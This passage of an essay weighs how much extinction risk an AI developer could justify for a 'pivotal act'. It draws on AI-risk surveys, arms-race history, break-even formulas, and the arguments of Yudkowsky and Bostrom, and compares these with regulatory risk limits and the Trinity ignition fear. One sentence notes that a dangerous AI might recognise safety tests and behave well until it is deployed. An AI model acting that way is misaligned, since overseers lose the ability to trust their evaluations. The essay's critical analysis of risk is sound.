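| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | None given | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people | By 2100 | Median 2% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | The same | By 2100 | Median 10% |
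| Nordic researchers | Extinction or comparable loss of control | By 2050 | From low to 60–80%; some declined to estimate |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Irving | Everyone dies | None given | About 50% |
| Amodei | A catastrophic outcome | None given | 10–25% |

The 10% figure appears repeatedly, but it refers to different periods and outcomes. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance by 2100 would mean about 1.4% per decade, while 10% per decade would mean about 54% by 2100. Disempowerment could also leave most people alive, so a developer can't use a survey that includes it to estimate how many deaths to expect.

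Survey results also depend on who answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions were written from the perspective of people who already feared extinction. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question before the event, and their mean answer was 50.5%. People who attend such events are probably more worried than most.

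People who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe don't claim to have measured it. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, but he has also said that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Asking AI systems doesn't help much. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and found that their answers varied far less than researchers' answers. But the models learned from much of the same text, so their answers aren't independent.

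None of these figures is b, because they include the chance that nobody builds AGI, that governments step in, and that this developer causes the disaster. A developer that uses a survey's 10% as the background risk may be counting its own system as part of the danger that the system is supposed to prevent.

If someone must still use one number, the choice between median and mean matters. The mean is the right average for expected deaths if every respondent is equally credible, because a one-in-ten chance that the risk is very high adds many expected deaths. But a few extreme answers can change the mean a lot, so it is better to repeat the calculation across the range of answers. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in the December 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less, half gave 10% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. If deploying makes sense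 only when b is above 25%, a developer who deploys is asking everyone else to accept the view of the most worried quarter of researchers.

### Two races that were misjudged

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Physicists who had fled Europe feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt. The fear was reasonable. Germany had Werner Heisenberg and other leading physicists, controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia, and in 1940 captured a plant in Norway that produced heavy water, which is useful in some reactors. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, because they thought Germany might be ahead.

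But by the middle of 1942, when the Manhattan Project was just starting, German officials had decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. German research continued on a small scale, mostly towards a reactor. The Allies found convincing evidence of this in November 1944, when Alsos, a scientific intelligence mission, captured a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg.

The first American test was still eight months away. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, left the project at the end of 1944 because his reason for joining no longer applied, but nearly everybody else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The project tested its bomb in July, after its physicists had calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In August, the United States used two bombs against Japan, which had never been the rival in the race. A developer that cites a rival as its reason to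 proceed should therefore say in advance what evidence about that rival would make it stop.

The second mistake began after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. American intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, far more than the United States, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting about how fast his factories made missiles. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave some of the highest estimates.

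In fact, the United States was ahead. In June 1961, American intelligence still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers. By September, satellite photographs had helped lower the estimate to between 10 and 25, and the true number seems to have been about four. The American government announced in October that it had the stronger force, but it went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. By then the Soviet Union was rapidly building missiles to catch up, so the Americans had helped cause the race they had wrongly believed they were losing.

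### When the fear is right

Two cases can't show how often people misjudge races, and sometimes the rival is doing what people fear. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and prepared smallpox, plague and anthrax as weapons. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western experts found this plausible. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

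Someone who predicted in 1975 that the Soviet Union would cheat would have been right, but would have waited fourteen years for proof. A developer's rivals may also hide what they do, so this is a fair objection to asking developers for conclusive evidence about them.

This doesn't mean that the United States should have restarted its own programme. American smallpox weapons would not have protected anyone from Soviet ones, but vaccines and a treaty with inspections might have. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet programme, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were secretly cheating too. So even in this case, the Soviets were racing against an offensive programme that the United States had ended.

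## Calculating the highest risk that would still reduce the danger

A developer that has estimated the background risk b can calculate how much risk its own system can carry before deploying it does more harm than holding back. The algebra is simple, but the result depends heavily on what the developer assumes about the act and what it counts as a benefit, so two people who agree on how dangerous a system is can arrive at very different limits.

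### The break-even probability

Deploying can end in catastrophe in two ways. The system may cause one itself, which has probability a, the deployment risk. If it doesn't, somebody else may still cause one later, and the chance of that depends on whether the act worked. Let catastrophe mean human extinction here, and let

- e be the chance that the act works, provided that deployment does no harm;
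- c be the risk that remains if the act works;
- d be the risk that remains if it fails.

The risk that remains after a harmless deployment is then an average of c and d, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

k = e·c + (1 − e)·d.

The total risk of deploying is a + (1 − a)k, and the total risk of holding back is b. Deploying is the less dangerous choice only if the first is smaller than the second, which means

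a < (b − k)/(1 − k).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Here it is for three invented cases:

| Case | b | e | c | d | k | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction is almost certain otherwise | 90% | 80% | 5% | 90% | 22% | 87% |
| Extinction is unlikely but possible | 20% | 80% | 5% | 20% | 8% | 13% |
| The act may backfire | 20% | 40% | 5% | 30% | 20% | 0% |

In the first case, k is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 22%, and the break-even is 0.68/0.78, or 87%. Deploying a system with an 80% chance of killing everyone would therefore still reduce the danger. The second case differs only in its lower background risk (and so a lower risk after a failed attempt), which reduces the highest acceptable deployment risk to 13%.

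In the third case, the act is less likely to work, and a failed attempt leaves the world in more danger than before, perhaps because rivals rush or a government seizes the system. The remaining risk equals the background risk, so even a perfectly safe deployment would not reduce the danger. Whenever failure makes things worse, the act's probability of working must exceed (d − b)/(d − c), which is 40% here, before any deployment risk is acceptable.

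The break-even can never be higher than b. If an act is certain to work and removes all later danger, k is zero and the break-even is exactly b. A developer that puts the background risk at 20% therefore contradicts itself if it wants to run a 25% risk with its own system.

A deployment risk below the break-even is also only a weak reason to deploy. Suppose the deployment risk in the second case is 10%. Deploying lowers the total risk from 20% to 17.2%, so the developer would run a 10% risk of killing everyone to reduce the total by less than three percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that reduction still saves about 224 million lives in expectation. But if the true deployment risk is 14%, deploying increases the danger.

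The other inputs matter just as much. Two plausible sets of guesses about a rival gave background risks of 7.5% and 28%. For the act in the second case, with d again equal to b, the limits are about 2% and 20%, so a fourfold difference in background risk becomes a tenfold difference in the limit. If the act gains only a few months, so that the risk after success is 15% rather than 5%, the limit in the second case drops from 13% to below 5%.

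All these probabilities must refer to the same event. A developer can't compare a 20% chance of extinction with a 20% chance that its system kills a billion people unless it first decides how much worse extinction is. That is a moral question, and the answer can change the limit more than any of the technical estimates can.

### Comparing deployment with waiting

The formula compares deploying now with never deploying, but a developer can usually also wait, do more safety work and decide later. An act that passes the break-even test can still be a mistake if waiting would be safer.

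Suppose the total risk is 40% if the developer never deploys and 30% if it deploys today. A year of further work would cut the total risk of deploying to 20%, but there is a 3% chance that a rival causes the catastrophe during that year. The total risk of waiting is

0.03 + 0.97 × 0.20 = 22.4%.

Deploying today is better than never deploying, but waiting is better than both. Waiting becomes the worse choice only if the chance of disaster during the year exceeds 12.5%. A developer that says it can't wait should therefore estimate how likely a catastrophe is during the delay and how much safer the system would be at the end of it. The total background risk doesn't provide either estimate, because most of that risk may be years away.

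The 22.4% figure also leaves out an advantage of waiting. After a year, the developer will know more about its system and its rivals, and if the news is bad, it can wait again or give up the plan, whereas it can't undo a deployment.

### Yudkowsky's fifty percent bar

The first case in the table helps explain the bar Yudkowsky set in *AGI Ruin*, a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. For someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that everyone dies otherwise, deploying a system with a 50% chance of killing everyone would lower the total risk to 61%.

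He did not expect anyone to stop at fifty percent. He thought practically all the difficulty of alignment lies in making it less than nearly certain that everybody dies, and that whoever managed this could probably get the risk below 5% with only slightly more effort. If there are any survivors, he wrote, alignment has been solved. The bar is his answer to people who think he demands a proof of safety or an AI with perfect values.

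Nate Soares used the same bar to define a "safe" AGI. He agreed that anybody who can meet it has probably just kept the AGI too weak to be useful. But he thought that if the AGI can also end the acute risk period, its developers have probably solved most of the alignment problem and can easily make the risk much lower. He also criticised people who refuse to take risks even when the benefits clearly outweigh them.

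Soares compared the task to finding a probabilistic circuit, one that uses randomness and sometimes gives a wrong answer. If the circuit is right 51% of the time, an engineer can run it repeatedly and take the majority answer. With 10,000 independent runs, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But this works because the runs are independent and a wrong answer does no harm. Copies of an AGI may all share the same flaw, and Yudkowsky himself argues that nobody gets a second try. So the comparison makes it plausible that a system that usually works can be improved, but it doesn't provide a way to improve an AGI.

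Both men's reasoning depends on extinction being nearly certain without a pivotal act. Because the break-even risk never exceeds the background risk, b, nobody who puts b below 50% can accept a 50% risk of the same catastrophe. If the act has an 80% chance of working and leaves a 5% risk afterwards, b has to be above 58% to justify that 50% risk. By the estimates of the half of AI researchers who put the danger at 10% or less in the latest AI Impacts survey, Yudkowsky's bar would be reckless.

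It also depends on a sharp divide between failure and success, with few systems in between. If that divide exists and a developer estimates its risk at 45%, then by Yudkowsky's reasoning, slightly more effort should bring the risk down to 5%. In the first case of the table, that would cut the total risk from 57% to 26%, so the developer should make the effort first unless the chance of catastrophe from the delay itself is above 42%. If the divide is real, there is almost never a good reason to deploy a system whose risk is only just low enough.

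But 45% might instead mean that the developer sees a 55% chance that it has solved alignment, in which case the system is safe, and a 45% chance that it hasn't, in which case everybody dies. More work of the same kind might not change those odds. The developer needs a test that can tell the two situations apart, and it may not have one. Someone familiar with Soares's views guessed he would say that the main obstacle to meeting the bar is that people mostly can't inspect the thoughts of current AI systems.

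If risk falls gradually as developers do more work, then accepting a fifty percent risk means accepting an even chance of killing a billion or more people. Someone who expects certain extinction otherwise might still accept that risk, but a developer that cites Yudkowsky's number without sharing his pessimism about everything else can't justify it that way.

### Bostrom's 97 percent

The calculation so far has counted only one benefit of deploying, a lower risk of extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) adds another in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He points out that 170,000 people die every day and that a successful superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. He compares launching one to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition rather than to Russian roulette, because people who refuse the surgery die too.

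His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. It has two main inputs:

- Without superintelligence, people live another 40 years on average. This is roughly the global life expectancy at birth, 73, minus the median age of a little over 30, rounded down.
- With it, everyone who survives the launch has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country for good. This is about 0.07% per year, so they live another 1,400 years on average.

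If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

and so when x is below about 97%. If people gained only 20 years, so that they lived another 60 instead of 40, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom thinks 1,400 years is conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, or let people make backup copies of their minds.

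Several readers took the paper to mean that a 97% risk is acceptable. Bostrom told one of them that this reading was highly misleading, because the model is only meant to show when a launch raises life expectancy under the stated assumptions. The paper also says that its analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

The model has no rivals in it, so it isn't about pivotal acts. But one can combine it with the break-even formula. If survivors live another L₀ years on average when the developer holds back and L₁ years when it deploys, deploying gives more expected years of life when

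a < 1 − [(1 − b)L₀]/[(1 − k)L₁].

When L₀ and L₁ are equal, this is the old formula. When b and k are zero, it is Bostrom's. For the second case in the table, with a background risk of 20% and 40 years left if the developer holds back, the results are:

| Years left to survivors of a successful deployment | Highest acceptable deployment risk |
|---|---|
| 36 | 3% |
| 40 | 13% |
| 60 | 42% |
| 1,400 | 98% |

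A developer can't simply use Bostrom's figure, because most proposed pivotal acts would not give anyone 1,400 years of life. Burning all GPUs would cause deaths and delay any medicine AI might have produced, so it belongs nearer the first row than the last. A developer that counts longer lives as a benefit has to show that its system would provide them, and that a safer system would not have provided them anyway a few years later.

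### How long Bostrom would wait

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching the system now with never launching it. Most of the paper is about when to launch if safety work makes the system less dangerous over time. Each year of waiting lowers the risk of the launch, but more people die before it happens.

Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r the rate at which the launch risk falls. Bostrom finds the launch date that gives people alive today the most expected years of life. His formula implies that one should wait until the risk is down to

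(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

and launch at once if it is already lower. The starting risk affects how long this takes, but it doesn't affect the level. These are the results for several speeds of safety progress:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
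| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

In the first row, safety research is barely progressing, and people would launch even at a 50% risk of extinction. Waiting a year in the model would lower that risk by only half a percentage point, while 2.5% of people would die in that time. Very fast progress also leads to short waits, because the work is soon finished.

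If the model gives a wait of three years, running it again a year later would give two years, because the answer depends on the level of risk, which will have fallen in the meantime. One reader had worried that the second answer would also be three years.

The death rate is a more serious problem. A constant rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. The model therefore exaggerates the cost of a short delay about threefold. With the actual death rate and safety progress of 10% per year, one should launch when the risk reaches about 6%, not 19%. (The difference shrinks for long delays, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it gets older.)

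Bostrom's more elaborate models change the results in other ways:

- **Discounting.** If people care less about years in the distant future, centuries of extra life count for less, and waiting becomes more attractive. But if life after the launch would also be much better, impatient people want it sooner.
- **Diminishing value.** Few people would flip a coin for double their remaining lifespan or immediate death. Bostrom uses a mild form of this caution, taken from health economics, and gets longer waits. Applied to his simplest model, with 40 and 1,400 years as fixed lifespans, it would lower the limit from 97% to about 93%.
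- **Other medicine.** If doctors could slow ageing without superintelligence, people could afford to wait much longer, because fewer would die in the meantime.
- **Who is worse off.** Old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time, so giving their interests extra weight favours an earlier launch.

The model that matters most for a developer with a nearly finished system has two phases. In the first, AGI does not yet exist, and researchers can study only its predecessors. In the second, they have the real system, and Bostrom expects a "safety windfall", with very rapid progress in safety research for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year, before the easy problems run out. The best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is then usually to pause for some months or a few years between building the system and deploying it fully.

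This weakens a developer's claim that it must deploy as soon as its system works, because deploying then would skip the months in which safety work achieves the most. Waiting may still be too dangerous if a rival is about to finish, but the developer should then explicitly compare the risks of waiting and deploying, as in the 22.4% example.

Bostrom also models safety tests. The developer starts by treating risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% as equally likely, which averages 50%. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk, so a single pass lowers the average to about 20%. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing, rather than to fix a date in advance. The model is optimistic in assuming that a very dangerous system almost always fails the tests. A real one might recognise a test and behave well until the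 developers deploy it.

### Counting future generations

The reasoning so far considers only people alive now. Bostrom calls this the person-affecting perspective and contrasts it with an impersonal one, which also counts everyone who might live later. The best-known statement of the impersonal view is his *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), which estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

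He concluded that people should not hurry, because galaxies last for billions of years. Ten million years is at most about 1% of that time, so lowering the risk of extinction by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. He wrote that for somebody who wants as many good lives as possible, almost the only thing that matters is whether humanity survives to settle the stars.

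Longer lives for today's people then hardly count, and the limit in the example with 1,400 extra years drops from 98% back to 13%, the same as when only the risk of extinction mattered. The best time to launch also changes. If h is the yearly risk of extinction while people wait and r is the yearly rate of safety progress, it is best to launch when the risk from launching has fallen to h/(h + r). With safety progress of 10% per year and a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, this is about 1%, compared with 19% in Bostrom's model.

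But the impersonal view isn't always the cautious one. If careless rivals raise the extinction risk to 5% per year, the limit is 32%. In the first case of the break-even table, somebody who cares only about humanity's survival should accept a deployment risk of up to 87%. On this view, the better choice is whichever makes extinction less likely, and a billion deaths matter very little if the survivors can rebuild. People who find that monstrous have a reason not to set the limit by this view alone.

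In 2003, Bostrom had already written that someone who cares mainly about existing people should put more emphasis on speed, because those people benefit only from technology that arrives before they die. He thought such a person would have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everybody. His 2026 paper calculates that balance, so it is less of a reversal than it looks.

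To test how much a little concern for the future would matter, one forum reader changed Bostrom's model so that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% per year, purely self-interested people would launch after about nine years, at a risk of 32%. By the reader's method, people willing to make that sacrifice would wait about 22 years, until the risk was 16%. So the high limits are quite fragile, since even people who value their own lives would reject them if they also cared somewhat about later generations.

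### When the benefit is wealth

Economists have studied the same choice using money instead of years. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should use an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% per year but might cause extinction in any year. He compares the growth with the value of the lives at stake. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption.

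Society should use the AI as long as that ratio is lower than the growth rate divided by the yearly extinction risk. If the risk is 1% per year, this second figure is 10, and using the AI is worthwhile at first. As people get richer, extra money means less to them and staying alive means more, so the ratio rises from 6, and they should stop when it reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly they tire of extra money, which economists measure by a number called risk aversion:

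| Risk aversion | Years of use | Consumption multiplies by | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead, growth divided by risk is 5, which is less than 6, so society should not use the AI at all. Jones says he made up both risk figures, but they still show that a difference no one could measure, between 1% and 2% a year, can change the answer from forty years of use to none.

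Cautious people accept so little risk because money can improve their lives only up to a limit. In Jones's example with a risk aversion of 2, life today is worth 6 on a scale where life with infinite wealth is worth 7. Nobody with those values should accept more than a one-in-seven chance of death, about 14%, for any amount of money. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result for an extinction risk that grows with the economy. If risk aversion is above 1, a planner should tolerate very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

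Jones finds a large exception when AI also makes people live longer. Even cautious people can then accept large risks, because they are risking years of life to gain more years of life. So Jones and Bostrom disagree less than their numbers make it seem. A developer that promises prosperity can justify only a small risk to moderately risk-averse people, but it can justify a large one if it credibly promises much longer lives.

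The calculations in this field are easy to get wrong. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's model to ask whether society should pause AI for safety. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code. Correcting it showed that pausing was best in some settings where the original results had not.

### Objections to Bostrom's argument

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, counts Bostrom among the people who have influenced him most. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) nevertheless calls Bostrom's paper reckless. He objects that Bostrom, who had spent years defending future generations, leaves them out and promises to deal with them in later work. Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He thinks Bostrom can always answer that he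 was only working out where one perspective leads, while policymakers may remember only that he recommended speed.

Policymakers could easily read the paper that way. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, headed his summary of it in *Import AI 445* "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (Clark, 2026).

Bostrom has answered similar complaints from forum readers by saying that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth knowing. He had examined the impersonal view in several earlier papers, and he thought that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people. One critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends as long as everybody alive has a good life.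 That seems right, and the 10% sacrifice example shows how much the difference matters. Bostrom's defence is fair as an account of how philosophers work, but it means that a developer can't use his figures as a limit without first defending the view behind them.

A second complaint is that the paper counts what would be good for people rather than what they want. Häggström thinks that if you asked ordinary people what risk of being killed by AI they would accept for a thousand years of life, most would think you were mad rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Bostrom also says nothing about their consent, which is a separate question from whether the gamble is a good one. He does discuss people's concern for their families, but he thinks it mostly cancels out, because the young want time for their parents and the old want safety for their grandchildren.

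The sharpest criticism came from a reader who noticed a footnote in which Bostrom writes that the probability of doom can be taken as the expected share of humanity that dies. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everybody dies is therefore exactly as good as the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Hardly anyone would accept the second option. But if future generations matter at all, the second is better than the first, because the survivors can have descendants, so anyone who rejects the second should also reject the first.

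Bostrom replied that killing a random part of humanity may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. He added that a lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal results, and that some people mind this. These distinctions are reasonable for a society deciding whether to slow down research, but they help a developer much less when it is about to carry out a pivotal act, because it would be deliberately doing the thing that might kill people.

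Other readers asked why the main calculation leaves out the chance that ordinary medicine will extend lives without superintelligence, or that doctors can preserve the dying until superintelligence is safe to build. Bostrom agreed that either would be a reason to wait longer, but he thought progress on ageing had been slow and noted that hardly anyone signs up for preservation. Another reader argued that extinction isn't the worst outcome, because whoever controls a superintelligence might enslave everybody else permanently. If there is a 5% chance of a fate just bad enough to cancel out 1,400 good years, the highest acceptable chance of extinction in the simplest model falls from 97% to 87%.

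Bostrom also assumes that everyone who survives will get the treatment, and changing that assumption has a much larger effect. Suppose that only 1% of people live another 1,400 years and the rest live another 40 as before. The average is then about 54 years, and the limit falls to 25%. At that limit, the other 99% of people would face a one-in-four chance of death and gain nothing from it.

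## Comparing the risk with limits used for other technologies

The highest acceptable risks calculated so far all depend on what would happen if the developer didn't act. Regulators of dangerous technologies usually set an absolute limit, a maximum probability of harm that doesn't depend on what others do. A nuclear plant operator, for example, can't get a looser limit because a neighbouring country runs less safe reactors. Nearly every risk discussed as acceptable for a pivotal act is far above these limits, so a developer has to explain why the limits shouldn't apply in its case.

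### How regulators set limits

Individual risk is the yearly probability that an activity kills one particular person, such as somebody who lives beside a chemical plant. Societal risk is the probability that a single event kills many people at once. Suppose each of 1,000 villagers faces a yearly risk of one in a million. If the risks are independent, about one villager dies every thousand years. If the risk comes from a chlorine tank whose failure would kill the whole village, all 1,000 die together about once every million years. The individual risk is the same in both cases, so regulators who want to treat the second differently need a separate limit on societal risk.

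They usually draw this limit as a line on a chart, with the number of deaths, N, along the bottom and the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least that many people up the side. The line slopes downwards because deadlier accidents have to be rarer. If the limit for N₀ deaths is F₀, the limit for N deaths is

F = F₀ × (N₀/N)^s.

When s is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer. When s is 2, it has to be a hundred times rarer, which treats one disaster with 1,000 deaths as much worse than 1,000 separate deaths.

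*Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides the risks from sites that handle dangerous chemicals into three zones. In the top zone, the operator must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. In the bottom zone, it only has to follow established good practice. In the middle zone, HSE tolerates a risk only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means that further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. HSE also treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year.

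*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects limits from several industries. The table combines some of these with reactor figures from What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* and the aviation figure from the US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

| Activity | Event | Limit or goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants, UK | Death of a particular member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
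| Reactors, US | Damage to the core | Below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| Reactors, US | Large early release of radiation | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
| Airliners, US | A failure that kills two or more people | About 1 in a billion per flight hour, or less |
| Transport of dangerous substances, UK | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per year, acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Fixed installations and tunnels, Switzerland | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion per year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

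The British and Swiss limits for 1,000 deaths differ by a factor of 100,000. Regulators agree much more closely about individual risk, and many use one in a million per year. Koessler and colleagues suspect that regulators mostly copied this figure from one another.

The American reactor figures are stand-ins for two broader goals of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The NRC says a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to their existing risk of dying of cancer. If other accidents kill five in every 10,000 people a year, the first goal comes to one in two million a year. The commission insists that these are "goals" and not limits. Reactors worldwide have done worse than the goal for core damage. At least five power reactors, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years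 of operation, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years.

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, faulty aircraft systems caused about four accidents in every ten million flight hours, and regulators wanted fewer than one. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so they allowed each failure a hundredth of that target rate. This gave aviation its limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each failure.

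The FAA treats the number as a guideline and says that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a failure meets it. It also requires that no single failure, whatever its probability, be able to cause a catastrophe. An AGI whose only safeguard was its alignment would break this rule, however confident its developers were that they had aligned it.

### Converting the limits to a single deployment

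None of these limits covers an event that kills everybody, and most apply per year, whereas a developer deploys a system once. One can still extend them. Take the British transport limit of one in 10,000 per year for 1,000 deaths. The death of eight billion people is eight million times worse by a simple count, so with s at 1, the limit is

10⁻⁴ ÷ (8 × 10⁶) = 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹ per year,

or one in 80 billion. If the developer may use up in one day all the risk that a plant could impose over 40 years, its limit is 40 times higher, about one in two billion.

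Other starting points give very different answers for the same 40-year allowance:

| Starting point | Highest acceptable chance of killing everyone |
|---|---|
| UK individual risk, upper boundary | 1 in 250 |
| UK individual risk, lower boundary | 1 in 25,000 |
| UK transport, upper boundary, s = 1 | 1 in 2 billion |
| Swiss installations, upper boundary, s = 1 | 1 in 200 trillion |
| UK transport, upper boundary, s = 2 | 1 in 16 quadrillion |

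The first two rows are much higher because limits on individual risk don't depend on whether anyone else dies too. They are the right comparison for someone who thinks extinction is no worse than their own death, and few people think that.

The conversion assumes that a limit set for accidents that kill at most thousands of people still makes sense for one that could kill billions. It counts only people alive today and uses an arbitrary allowance of 40 years. It also assumes that a pivotal act is like a chemical plant, in that society would lose something useful without it but would survive. Anyone who rejects this last assumption will reject the result. But the limit in the first row is about as high as this comparison can give, and a developer with a 10% deployment risk would still be at 25 times that limit, while Yudkowsky's 50% bar is 125 times as high.

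### The fear that Trinity would ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, physicists planning the American atomic bomb discussed whether it might destroy the world. Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might be hot enough to fuse nearby atomic nuclei. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, they feared that fusion would spread without stopping through the hydrogen in the oceans or the nitrogen in the air.

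Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Compton later told the novelist Pearl Buck that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. But at the time both men feared a German bomb, so they decided to carry on while physicists worked out how large the danger was.

A reaction can spread through the air only if burning nitrogen releases energy faster than the hot air loses it as radiation. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller found that the air always loses energy faster. They also considered a fusion bomb with a volume of over 1,000 cubic metres. Even then, according to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023), electrons in the air would pass so much energy to light through the Compton effect that the reaction would die out. Their report is from August 1946, a year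 after the first nuclear test, Trinity, but physicists had done the essential calculations before the test.

The best-known figure in the story has much weaker support than the physics. Buck's 1959 article reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) couldn't see how any meaningful calculation would have produced this figure. The 1946 report contains no numerical probability and nothing from which to derive one. It does acknowledge a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and it recommends further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

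In 2000, Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, about this. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". He thought the conditions for ignition could not arise, so there was no meaningful probability to give. Kent still believes Compton said it, because Compton never corrected an article that portrayed him as willing to gamble with everyone's life. If he did say it, he thought three in a million was about the highest risk anyone should accept for the sake of the bomb. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, that amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

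Everyone who judged the risk worked for the project, which was secret, so no outside body could check the calculation or object to the limit. Germany's surrender before the test probably did not change the decision to go ahead, because by then the physicists were confident that the air would not burn. An essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* still revived the worry in the 1970s.

Compton, whom people often cite as a model for AI developers, apparently set a limit on the risk of extinction and was prepared to lose the war rather than exceed it. He was comparing extinction with a Nazi victory, which most of humanity would have survived. A developer who proposes a pivotal act claims that acting and not acting both carry a risk of extinction, so we can't infer from Compton's limit what risk he would have accepted in that position.

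### The safety reviews of particle colliders

In 1999, newspapers asked whether RHIC, a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, could destroy the Earth. RHIC would smash gold nuclei together. The most discussed fear was that this would create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that turns everything it touches into the same kind of matter.

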